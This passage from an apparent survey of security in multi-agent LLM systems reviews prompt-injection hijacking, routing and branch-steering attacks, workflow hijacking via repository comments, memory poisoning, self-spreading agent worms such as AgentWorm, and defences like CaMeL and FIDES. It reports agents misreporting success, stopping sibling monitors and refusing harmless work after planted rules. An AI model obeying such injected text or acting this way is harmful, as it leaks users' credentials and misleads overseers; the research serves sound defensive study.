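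The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, including three ways of coordinating agents in AutoGen. The models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all date from 2024. For each combination they varied the error message and the user's request, with 60 runs in total. These are the success rates for a malicious web page that led the system to download a file and open it:

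| Framework and coordination | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Reported average |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 58% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 64% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 58% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested | 53% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 45% |

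For AutoGen and MetaGPT, the reported averages are lower than the plain means of the columns, which range from 49% to 77%. Success also varied with how the attack was delivered. When a single page contained both the false error and the code, the average success rate in AutoGen fell to 19–22%. A screenshot of the page, with no machine-readable text, worked 27–36% of the time.

Triedman and colleagues compared their hijacking attack with three prompt injection templates from earlier research, which succeeded in 0–1% of runs. A false error that persuades a model to run a file is still a prompt injection in the usual sense, although they conclude that hijacking is a different kind of attack. Imitating a system message worked far better than the three older templates, but other injections might also have succeeded.

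### Newer models

In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) tested a related attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 and on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They built a CrewAI team with separate specialists for shopping, research and files, and compared it with a single agent that had the same tools. The user asked for a purchase and told the system to look online for fixes if anything went wrong. The shop's checkout always returned an error. An attacker's forum post offered a false fix, which brought the file specialist into the task and led it to upload the user's login session to the attacker's site.

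| Model | Team of agents | Single agent |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 58% |

Each figure covers 36 runs, a third of them with extra safety rules in the agents' instructions. Those rules stopped every attack on Sonnet 4.6 but barely helped the GPT-5.2 team. The lower rate for that team is not good evidence of resistance, because in 22 of 26 failed attacks on the GPT teams, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed. The task also made the attack easier, because the user had authorised the system to apply advice from strangers.

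Stronger models resist fixed sets of attacks much better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted a standard injection benchmark to teams led by an orchestrator and ran 949 attacks per model. Without an added defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that the zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, not immunity to adaptive ones.

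An attacker can also make an orchestrator send work to the wrong specialist agent. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports that these routing attacks succeeded in 32% of attempts on its six-agent system for analysing financial documents. In one version, injected text made the orchestrator give compliance work to a coding agent that had no compliance rules. The 32% figure is the highest among the three models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), so it overstates the risk for a typical model even of that generation.

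### When agents refuse and the system goes ahead

When a user asked GPT-4o directly to run the malicious code, it never did, and it refused outright in 72% of those runs. In the hijacking runs, it ran such code 58–90% of the time. The difference is partly because no agent in a hijacked run receives an openly harmful request. One agent reports an error, another proposes a workaround, and a third runs a file because another agent asked it to.

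Triedman and colleagues also saw systems carry on after an agent had recognised the danger. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-browsing agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and the code executor ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent added warnings to the code but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator acted on that metadata and ordered the code to run.

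The Sonnet 4.6 results suggest a similar gap. Malla and Siby found that the model leaked the login session in 32% of its runs, although it warned the user of an attack in 94%. Only 6% of runs lacked a warning, so most of the leaks came with one. A warning in the final answer comes too late to prevent the upload.

A model's refusal protects the system only if the surrounding program stops in response. The invoice router instead sends every verdict other than "clear" back to the Analyst, so a Checker that refuses to approve a suspicious invoice will soon see it again. If the Checker wrongly clears such an invoice on 5% of passes, it has a 40% chance of clearing it within ten independent passes. The developer could add a third destination that ends the run and alerts a person.

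### Workflows hijacked through repository comments

The studies above used test systems, but *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the problem in published workflows. It examined 112,568 workflows for GitHub Actions, which runs automated steps when something happens in a code repository, and 9,154 templates for n8n, a visual automation tool. Some of these workflows call an AI agent when a stranger posts a comment or proposes a code change. The agent may have access to passwords and keys that the stranger cannot see.

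The tool JAW first finds a path from an event that an outsider can cause to a step that calls an agent. It represents the workflow as a graph in which each edge has a guard, a condition that must hold before the run can follow it. The condition for the whole path is the conjunction of its guards, γ₁ ∧ γ₂ ∧ … ∧ γₙ. A solver then looks for values of the fields the attacker controls that satisfy all the guards. A typical guard requires a comment to begin with a certain word, which anyone can type. JAW next runs the workflow to see where the comment ends up in the model's context and which tools the agent can actually use. Finally, a language model writes an attack and revises it after each failure.

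JAW could hijack eight of the n8n templates and 4,174 of the GitHub workflows, or 3.7% of the GitHub sample. The share is probably higher among workflows with agents, because the researchers did not limit the sample to those. The affected workflows used 15 shared components, including official ones for Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Fendley and colleagues use "hijacking" more broadly than Triedman and colleagues. The attacker in Fendley's study usually meets the existing conditions for reaching the agent, without changing the route, and then makes the agent misuse its access, most often to leak credentials.

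Existing defences often failed. The researchers describe 11 cases individually. Six had warnings or similar safeguards in the prompt, and three of those six also had restrictions in code. In a closer test of three workflows, covering nine combinations of workflow and model, JAW defeated both kinds of defence every time, after an average of two to six attempts. When the researchers withheld the information JAW had gathered about the route to the agent, it failed in eight of the nine combinations. Requiring a maintainer to start the agent helps, but an attacker can hide text from the maintainer or edit a harmless comment after the maintainer has read it.

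The researchers ran these attacks on private copies with fake credentials and gave maintainers 45 days' notice before publication. By the time of writing, maintainers had sent seven acknowledgements and made seven fixes or mitigations, and companies including GitHub, Google and Anthropic had paid bounties. Google fixed the flaw in its Gemini component. Of the 11 individual cases, three had earned a bounty, four had been acknowledged and four had only been reported. Seven fixes is a small number compared with 4,174 workflows, but one fix to a shared component can protect many of them. Fendley and colleagues advise maintainers to restrict who can trigger an agent, which credentials and tools it receives, and where it can send output.

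### Fixing the route in advance

The main defense against control-flow hijacking is to choose the route before any model reads untrusted content. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call this plan-then-execute. The model lists the actions it will take based on the user's request. A program then carries out the list, and nothing a tool returns can add an action. For example, a request to send today's schedule to a manager becomes two steps, reading the calendar and then emailing the manager. Hidden text in the calendar cannot add a third step, but it can change what the email contains.

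This would block the false error in Triedman and colleagues' tests, as long as the plan for reading a page did not include running code. Fixing only the order of the agents is not enough. AutoGen's Round-Robin calls its agents in a set order, but attacks still succeeded in 60–100% of runs, depending on the model, because each agent could decide what to do on its turn.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several related patterns, which leave the attacker different amounts of room:

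| Pattern | How it works | What hostile content can still affect |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Action-selector | The model picks from a list of predefined actions and never sees their results | No later choice of action |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its actions before it reads outside data | The inputs to those actions |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
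| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles outside data only by reference, while a second model without tools reads it | The values behind the references |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes the plan as a program | The values the program handles |

In one example of map-reduce, an agent searches files for invoices. A separate model checks whether each file is an invoice, so the harm from a malicious file is limited to little more than being miscounted as one.

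### What a fixed route leaves open

*SPA* (2026) describes a plan that runs every step the user intended but transfers money to an attacker's bank account. *PlanGuard* (2026) calls this argument hijacking, as opposed to function hijacking, in which the attacker makes the agent call an unrelated tool. A false `account` in the invoice graph is another example of argument hijacking.

An attacker can also exploit a plan's branches without adding a step, by supplying false information that selects a harmful branch already in the plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) named this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, whose plans must include branches for pop-ups and other surprises. For example, an agent whose plan includes closing cookie notices can be made to click an advertisement disguised as one. In the invoice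 graph, the same thing happens when a supplier tricks the Checker into writing "clear".

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, found that fixing an agent's plan in advance gives little protection here. Their attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with a fixed plan. Both agents used a small model with 7 billion parameters to read the screen, so the attacks might succeed less often with a stronger model. The researchers then set limits on each branch before the run, such as which sites it could contact and which values it could submit. No attack in their benchmark succeeded against this version, and it kept 97% of the fixed-plan agent's performance on harmless tasks. However, the same researchers designed both the benchmark and the defence, and their attacker could not adapt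 to the particular plan. For the Payer, a comparable limit would accept only account numbers from the supplier register, whatever `verdict` contained.

Even when each agent follows a fixed plan, an attacker can change what the whole system does. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three GPT-5.2 agents running CaMeL, a defence that turns each agent's plan into a program. The orchestrator asked a database agent for details of job applicants and put a summary into its request to a notification agent. The summary carried an instruction hidden in the database, so the notification agent received it as part of a trusted request. That agent made its plan only after receiving the request, and it included a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The other two agents followed their original plans.

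The researchers also prove that in any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted content, that content can change the system's plan for at least one user request. The proof assumes that, for some request, an agent will pass one tool's result to another tool or agent. This gap had little effect on their benchmark, where separate plans reduced average attack success across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. All the remaining successful attacks used the gap, and keeping tool results out of the instructions that agents send each other stopped them.

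### The cost in adaptability

Fixing the plan early also prevents an agent from responding to what it finds. *Learning to Inject* (2026) argues that such designs sacrifice the flexibility that makes agents useful. In the shopping task in Malla and Siby's study, for example, the user wanted the system to find a fix online and apply it, but no planner can list the steps of a fix before reading it.

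How much a fixed plan reduces performance depends on the task and the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving each agent a fixed plan lowered success rates on a benchmark of industrial maintenance work by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. On general computer tasks, Foerster and colleagues' plans retained at most 57% of frontier models' performance. These plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, and roughly half of their steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. Plans for office tasks with well-defined tools averaged 52 lines and about four branches. More branches make a plan more adaptable, but they also give an attacker more paths to steer the agent towards.

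One compromise is to let the orchestrator choose freely but check its choices against a graph of permitted messages. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, such a monitor caught 84% of attacks on the orchestrator. It looked for unexpected recipients, unusual volumes and steps out of order, so it could miss a hijack that follows a normal-looking path.

The invoice graph needs less flexibility than a shopping assistant, so its developer could replace the Checker's verdict with ordinary code that compares `account` with the supplier register and sends every mismatch to a person. An attacker could no longer use persuasive text to make the router choose the Payer, but a supplier who had really changed banks would have to wait for someone to update the register.

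## Inherited memory and self-copying instructions

A run of the invoice graph ends when the Payer finishes, and the next invoice starts with an empty shared state. An instruction hidden in one invoice can't affect the next unless something carries it over. Many agents keep notes in a memory that lasts between sessions, read configuration files every time they start, and hand part of their context to new subagents. An injected instruction that gets into any of these can keep working after the user has deleted the email that delivered it. If it also makes agents copy it to others, it can reach agents that the attacker never contacted.

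### How an instruction outlives its run

Suppose the developer gives the Analyst a memory file for notes on suppliers, such as where each one prints its account number. A fraudulent invoice leads the Analyst to note that a large supplier has changed banks. The Checker stops the fraud that day because the new account is not in the supplier register, but the note remains. A month later the real supplier sends a genuine invoice. The Analyst relies on its note and writes the attacker's number into `account`. A filter that inspects the genuine invoice finds nothing wrong with it, so the company depends on the Checker catching the number again.

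Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, write this pattern as W(f, t₁) ≺ R(f, t₂) ≺ A(t₃), where ≺ means "happens before". W is a write of attacker-influenced text to a file f, R is a later read that brings the file into a model's context, and A is a high-risk action. They argue that the read can be more dangerous than the write, contrary to the usual view in security that reading mainly threatens secrecy. A poisoned file has no effect until a model reads it, after which it can change every decision the model makes.

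Zha and Wang built a tool that traces data through an agent framework's source code, from file reads to the places where the program assembles the model's context. In three open-source frameworks, they found 31 files or similar stores that an agent could write to and whose contents later returned to its context. Of these, 26 entered the user's part of the prompt and five entered the system prompt. Models obeyed planted text more often in the user's part, but Zha and Wang describe the rates only as "high" and "lower".

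Zha and Wang propose a defence that breaks the sequence at several points. It stops text that an agent wrote under outside influence from re-entering the context, locks the start-up files, keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory, and reduces what an agent may do after it reads outside content. They prove that no injected instruction can complete the sequence under these rules, provided the program never loses track of which text an attacker could have influenced.

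Much of the research on persistence uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's computer and communicates through messaging apps. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a false policy rule in the agent's long-term memory, and it then refused harmless requests in later sessions. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent may keep retrieving planted text long after the original source has disappeared. Text planted in OpenClaw's configuration files has even more authority, because the program puts these files in the system prompt at every start without checking who changed them. By default, the agent can edit the files itself.

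### What a subagent inherits

*When Child Inherits* models a system of agents as a tree. The main agent a₀ is the root, and every other agent has one parent. If agent a starts subagent b, the memory that b can access, m(b), depends on which of three inheritance modes applies. With full inheritance, b may receive all of m(a). With partial inheritance, it may receive only a selection σ(a, b) that the parent specifies. With no inheritance, it receives nothing.

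A secure framework has to enforce three rules:

- **Memory isolation:** m(b) stays within m(a), σ(a, b) or the empty set, depending on the mode.
- **Resource access:** Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)), where ρ(b) is the subagent's role and τ lists the tools and services that the role may use.
- **Termination:** an agent may stop another only if it has permission to stop agents and is either the other agent's direct parent or the main agent.

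The memory rule enforces the chosen mode but does not make it safe. Under full inheritance, a child can receive a hostile instruction from its parent without breaking the rule. If every agent in the tree copies everything to its children, one injection into the main agent reaches all its descendants. Claude's subagents normally start without the parent's conversation, so they inherit less, but the parent can still repeat an injected instruction in the task description.

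The researchers demonstrated four flaws in OpenClaw and proposed a fix for each. To test memory isolation, they told the main agent to read out a file whenever a user said "popcorn". They then started a subagent to tell jokes about history and used the word in a message to it. The subagent read out the file, although nobody had given it that instruction. The proposed fix divides the parent's memory into labelled segments and copies to the child only the segments its role permits, so the joke-telling subagent would not receive the popcorn instruction. This requires the program to label each segment correctly when writing it, a problem the researchers leave to future work. A child may also need the segment that contains the attack, as the Analyst needs the text of the invoice.

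Even a correctly limited copy can go out of date. If the parent deletes an injected instruction after starting a child, the child still has it. The researchers treat this as a breach of memory isolation over time. In their demonstration, the main agent recorded that a shared file was safe while a subagent was overwriting it, and neither detected what the other had done. Their fix is a shared log of changes and withdrawals, which agents check before they act on anything in memory. A model might ignore the log's entries, so the stronger version puts the check in the framework's code, which rejects any action based on an outdated copy.

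OpenClaw also broke the resource rule by giving every subagent all tools except those for managing sessions, whatever its role. One subagent, whose starting task didn't involve running commands, ran a disguised program when told to and set it to start again at each login. A registry restores the rule by recording a subagent's permitted tools when it starts, and the framework checks every call against that list. Nobody can extend the list later, and a parent agent can't grant a permission it lacks. An attacker may still get the model to request a forbidden tool, but the request fails.

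To test termination, the researchers started two subagents that followed the price of Bitcoin and told one to stop the other, which it did even though it was only a sibling. An attacker could use this flaw to stop an agent that monitors or verifies the others' work. The registry fixes the flaw by letting a subagent stop only its own children. The framework suspends any other stop request until the shared parent approves it.

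The flaws also appeared with five language models, from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. The researchers conclude that the framework is at fault and that changing the language model does not help. They give no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the failures can happen but not how often. They argue for the fixes by reasoning from their own model and report no test of a working version. Two other frameworks, Hermes Agent and Agent Zero, were harder to exploit because they pass less memory to subagents and have no long-lived subagents that could stop a sibling. The researchers attribute this more to missing features than to deliberate security design.

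### Self-copying prompts

A self-copying prompt is an injected instruction that makes a model reproduce the instruction where another model will read it. *Prompt Infection* demonstrated this kind of spread between agents in one pipeline. When such a prompt moves between separate systems without further help from the attacker, researchers call it a worm, after the older programs that copy themselves from computer to computer.

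The best-known early example is Morris II, which Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Ron Bitton presented in March 2024. IT Brew's *AI worms demonstrate 'new kind of cyberattack'* (2024) traces the name to a 1988 worm that reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the network. Morris II attacked email assistants that store messages in a database and look them up when they write replies. After a hostile email enters the database, the assistant retrieves it and copies its instructions into an outgoing message. The recipient's assistant then stores that message. The instructions could also make the assistant leak personal data.

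The researchers hid working prompts in text and images, but IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI 'worm' targeting generative AI systems* notes that they did not test a publicly available assistant. Morris II did not permanently compromise the agent, and it stopped spreading from an assistant once the database search no longer returned the hostile email.

In these attacks, hostile text spreads through the model. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different threat, malware that uses its own language model to choose and write an attack for each computer it finds. Defences against prompt injection would not stop this malware, because it can also attack computers that don't run an agent.

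### AgentWorm

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combined a self-copying prompt with lasting control of the agent. The researchers ran unmodified OpenClaw agents in an isolated test network. An infected agent approached another in a shared channel and tried to get hostile instructions into the other agent's configuration file. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the instructions stayed in the file, the attacker's task ran after a restart, and the newly infected agent passed the instructions on.

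The instructions could arrive through a web page, a direct message or a skill, which is a package of instructions and scripts that gives an agent a new ability. OpenClaw users share skills through a public marketplace. The researchers combined these three routes with three harmful tasks and five models, and ran each combination 50 times, for 2,250 trials. These are the success rates:

| Model | Web page | Shared skill | Direct message | Overall |
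| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Attacks through shared skills succeeded most often overall, at 82%. GLM-5 resisted most attacks from web pages and direct messages but accepted 90% of those that came through a skill. But the researchers had installed the skill packages beforehand, so the 82% may leave out cases where a real agent or its owner would have refused to install one.

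The infected agent could make up to three attempts on each target, of up to eight conversational turns each. The extra attempts raised the success rate from 54% to 78% against DeepSeek-V3.2, but only from 48% to 56% against GLM-5.

To test whether the attack depended on OpenClaw's code, the researchers adapted it to Hermes Agent, which scans new skills for dangerous commands and loads their full text only when needed. The scanner blocked the original attacks every time but missed the adapted versions because it looks for known patterns and does not interpret meaning. With MiniMax-M2.5, the adapted attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for shared skills on OpenClaw with the same model.

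### What limited the spread

The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops, using MiniMax-M2.5, the model that had complied most. Chains that used shared skills averaged 4.8 hops and those that used web pages averaged 4.1, because each new victim received an exact copy of the original file. Chains of direct messages averaged only 3.0 hops. In these chains, a model rewrote the instructions at every hop, making them vaguer and less commanding; a coordinator's order, for example, might become a colleague's suggestion.

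The success rate per hop was 96% for skills and 74% for direct messages. By the formula pⁿ, an instruction has an 82% chance of surviving five hops through skills and a 22% chance through messages. Rewriting does not reliably stop the spread, though. Zha and Wang used language models to search for wording that keeps its effect after another model summarises it, and they report spread over three hops between different frameworks.

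Warnings in the agents' standing instructions helped only partly. In tests with four of the models, general advice to be careful reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%. Adding a rule to treat outside content as data lowered it to 53%, and a further rule against editing configuration files at anyone else's request, to 37%. The agent often read the protective rule and the hostile instruction from the same file, gave them equal authority and followed the more specific one.

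Controls outside the model had a larger effect, but they stopped different parts of the attack:

| Control | Instructions stayed in file | Attacker's task ran | Agent passed them on | All three |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Restricted shell commands | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting shell commands, which an agent uses to run programs on its computer, blocked the harmful tasks. The overall rate of 0% is misleading because the agents still saved the instructions and passed them on, and so could infect an agent that lacked the restriction.

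The sandbox stopped the attack completely. OpenClaw ran the agent's tools in a temporary container and discarded it at the end of the session, so changes to the configuration never reached the real file. This works because AgentWorm has to change a file, so the sandbox would not stop a prompt that spreads entirely through conversation during a single session.

Few users seem to have turned these controls on. Zhang and colleagues collected public OpenClaw configuration files from GitHub and could read 82 of them. None enabled the sandbox, and three restricted commands. None of the 50 files from users' backups or active deployments enabled the sandbox or restricted commands. Most of the backups required a login, but a login does not stop an attack in a message the agent is allowed to read. People who publish their configuration may be less careful than others, so the sample can't establish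 how common the sandbox is among all users. One user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands, and weakened the setting. The researchers recommend enabling the sandbox by default.

### When an infection grows

The reproduction number used earlier for false claims also applies to self-copying prompts. It is R = k × p, where k is the number of new contacts an agent makes while infected and p is the chance of transmission per contact. The infection grows if R is above 1. With five contacts and a 0.3 chance of transmission, R is 1.5, so one infected agent infects 1.5 others on average, those infect 2.25, and the tenth generation has about 58. With three contacts, R is 0.9, and the outbreak ends after an average of ten infections, including the first.

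Small changes near the threshold therefore have large effects. At R = 1.5, sandboxing slightly more than a third of the agents, chosen at random, would bring R below 1 and protect many of the others too. Growth also slows as the infection spreads, because contacts with agents that are already infected don't cause new infections.

Zhang and colleagues projected how AgentWorm might spread among 40,000 agents that each contact five others per cycle of interaction. Multiplying five by the measured success rates gives 4.2 new infections per infected agent per cycle for MiniMax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. An agent stays infected until someone cleans it. Suppose each agent contacts k others per cycle, each contact succeeds with probability p, and operators clean a share γ of infected agents each cycle. Under the researchers' assumptions, the number of infections is at first multiplied by (1 + kp)(1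 − γ) per cycle. With five contacts and a success rate of 0.3, this is 2.5 × (1 − γ), so the infection shrinks only if operators clean more than 60% of infected agents every cycle. In the projection, cleaning half of them each cycle left 37–58% of agents infected in the long run, depending on the model.

The projection depends on k, the number of contacts per agent, which the researchers set to five without measuring how many other agents a typical OpenClaw agent meets. An agent that talks only to its owner has almost none, while one in a busy group chat may have hundreds. The projection also gives every agent the same number of contacts, although in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* false claims spread more easily when a few agents had many links.

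An isolated testbed can't show how people would respond either. On a live network, someone may notice an odd request and intervene, other messages compete for the agent's attention, and platforms may shorten or block the hostile text. Some owners change the default settings. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread and lower success per hop in practice. Their 63% is best read as the success rate against default settings with no one watching.

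### Cases outside the laboratory

*The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat* reports that researchers at Simula Research Laboratory found 506 posts with hidden prompt injections on Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents. These posts made up 2.6% of the sample. The count does not show that any of them made agents copy them.

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, has demonstrated a self-copying prompt in Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Willison (2026) explains in *AI Worming through Word* that the attacker hides instructions in a document that someone later uses as source material. Copilot may then alter the new document and copy the hidden instructions into it, and the new document can infect others without the original. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, describes a market analysis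 whose hidden instructions make Copilot falsify a financial report, which then infects further reports.

Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026, but two attempted fixes failed. Måløy disclosed the technique on 28 July, 144 days after reporting it, but withheld the exact prompt. It still worked at that point, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. This was a demonstration, not an outbreak. Each step needs a person to use an infected document with Copilot, so k depends on how often people reuse documents.

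A real outbreak in 2026 used agents' configuration files, although ordinary malware did the copying. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes a worm that steals a developer's GitHub credentials and adds files for AI coding tools to every code repository the developer can change. When a colleague opens one of these repositories, some of the files run the malware directly, while others instruct the coding agent to run it. *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories after an attack by Miasma, an earlier strain of the worm.

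A filter against prompt injection would catch at most the files that contain instructions to the model. Fogel advises developers to treat all configuration files for coding agents as untrusted programs and to review them before opening a repository in an AI tool. If a machine may already be infected with the worm, developers should disconnect the machine from the network and remove the malware before they cancel the stolen credential, because the malware can respond to the cancellation by deleting the user's files.

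## Tracking data and limiting permissions across the graph

Kim and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from attacks that use false data, such as payment values that an attacker supplies. Taint tracking can stop both because it does not have to recognise an attack. The program labels data by its origin, carries the label to everything derived from that data, and checks the labels before any action that is hard to undo. Permissions limit harm by restricting what an agent can do, even after an attacker has deceived it.

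### Following a label through the invoice graph

Suppose the developer of the invoice graph labels every field of the shared state as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Whatever arrives by email starts as U. The supplier register is T because only the company's staff can edit it. When a node combines several pieces of data, the result is trusted only if all of them are. Researchers write this as U ⊔ T = U, where the join, ⊔, gives the stricter of two labels.

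Model calls are the difficult part. The program can't tell which words of the invoice influenced the Analyst's answer, so it gives the answer the join of the labels of everything the model read:

ℓ(output) = ℓ(x₁) ⊔ ℓ(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ)

A summary of the invoice is therefore as untrusted as the invoice, even if the two share no words. In one run, the labels move like this:

| Step | Reads | Result |
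| :- | :- | :- |
| Reader opens the invoice | Email attachment (U) | `text` (U) |
| Analyst extracts the payment details | `text` (U) | `amount` (U), `account` (U) |
| Checker consults the register | `text`, `amount`, `account` (all U), register (T) | `verdict` (U), `notes` (U) |
| Router chooses the next node | `verdict` (U) | The decision to run the Payer (U) |
| Payer tries to pay | `amount` (U), `account` (U) | Blocked, because the rule for payments requires T |

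Reducers also need a rule for updating labels. A new `account` value replaces the old value and its label. But the reducer for `notes` appends, so one untrusted note makes the whole field untrusted for the rest of the run. The program also has to save the labels in each checkpoint, or a resumed run would start with unlabelled data.

These rules stop the fraudulent payment but also every genuine one, because the payment details always come from a supplier's document. The developer needs a controlled way to change a label from U to T, which researchers call endorsement. For example, ordinary code could use the invoice only to identify the supplier, then take the account number from the register. Strictly, that number still depends on an untrusted name, but the developer can accept this exception because the name can only select an account the company already knows. The amount also needs a trusted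 source, such as a purchase order.

### FIDES and CaMeL

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies such rules to a single agent. FIDES labels each piece of data with its trustworthiness and the set of people who may read it. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text derived from both. Before a tool call, the program can check two rules. The first allows a consequential action only if its arguments are trusted and the decision to take it was based on trusted data. The second allows a message to be sent only if all its recipients may read what it contains. The second rule would keep the data among people who already have access to it, but it would not prevent an injection by itself.

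In a simple agentic loop, one untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted, and the agent can't take any consequential action after that. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to a tool. If it needs information from the email, it can query a quarantined second model, which has no tools and stores its answer in another variable. If a user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of three emails, the planner never reads the emails, so its choice of recipient stays trusted even though the summary is untrusted. A policy can allow that combination.

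The planner can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list. FIDES records this restriction in the label, and a policy may let an untrusted yes or no influence a consequential action because it carries only one bit. Developers should use this exception carefully, because the invoice graph's `verdict` is also a single bit and it determines whether the run reaches the Payer.

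Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted injections. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack. Without the policy checks, practical attacks still worked, so hiding data in variables is not enough. With them, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. The guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so someone who can watch the order of an agent's tool calls may still infer secrets from its decisions. The guarantee also assumes correct labels and trustworthy tools.

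CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in the same year, separates planning from reading more strictly. A privileged model writes a Python program from the user's request alone, and a quarantined model extracts values from outside data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up, describes how an interpreter runs the program, tags every value with its capabilities (what the program may do with it) and checks the security policies at each tool call. An injection can change a variable's value but cannot give the planner an instruction. FIDES lets its planner read a variable's contents, which makes the planner's context untrusted, whereas CaMeL's planner never sees the contents.

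Both designs reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss on AgentDojo at up to 30%, but they consider the usual comparison unfair. Agents without such defences often ask a person to approve each consequential action, and benchmarks don't count that work. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks without human approval and FIDES completed 50.1%. The researchers' own extension, Prudentia, completed 59.1% because its planner receives the labels and policies and can plan around them.

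Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a document once instead of approving each action based on it. A to-do list of ten items then needs one decision instead of ten. But if the person overlooks a hidden instruction, it becomes trusted along with the rest of the document. The researchers assumed in their measurements that people reject every malicious action.

### Where labels get lost

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) groups FIDES and CaMeL with newer systems that track influence in more detail. One is NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues present in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026). They describe three ways a tracker can lose the connection between a source and a sink. An agent may rewrite a patient's record in polished language, so that none of the original phrases remain. A poisoned search result may make the agent call a different tool without any of the attacker's words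 appearing in the call. Or an agent may store a confidential forecast in memory and use it in a report three days later, after the program has discarded the forecast's labels.

NeuroTaint compares meanings as well as words, saves the origin of data together with the memory, and tests whether the agent would still have taken an action without the suspicious source. On 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks, it achieved an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline modelled on FIDES. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. Cai and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and the comparison may understate how well FIDES performs. In FIDES as Costa and colleagues designed it, a planner that has read a poisoned search result carries the untrusted label into every later choice of tool, so it should catch the redirected call that the baseline missed.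 NeuroTaint also analyses the log only after a run ends, so it could help the company investigate a fraudulent payment but could not stop one.

Labels can also disappear when one agent puts untrusted data into its request to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and their attack on three CaMeL agents relied on it. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions, which accepts only trusted text, and another for values from tools, which keep their labels. For example, an orchestrator for invoices would ask the Payer to pay the amount in one variable to the account in another, and the Payer's planner would see neither value. The researchers tested multi-CaMeL without policies on what each tool may receive, which would be needed to stop a payment to a false account number. Their results therefore cover attacks that change the agents' plans,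 not those that put false values into a correct plan.

### SafeFlow: holding back the final action

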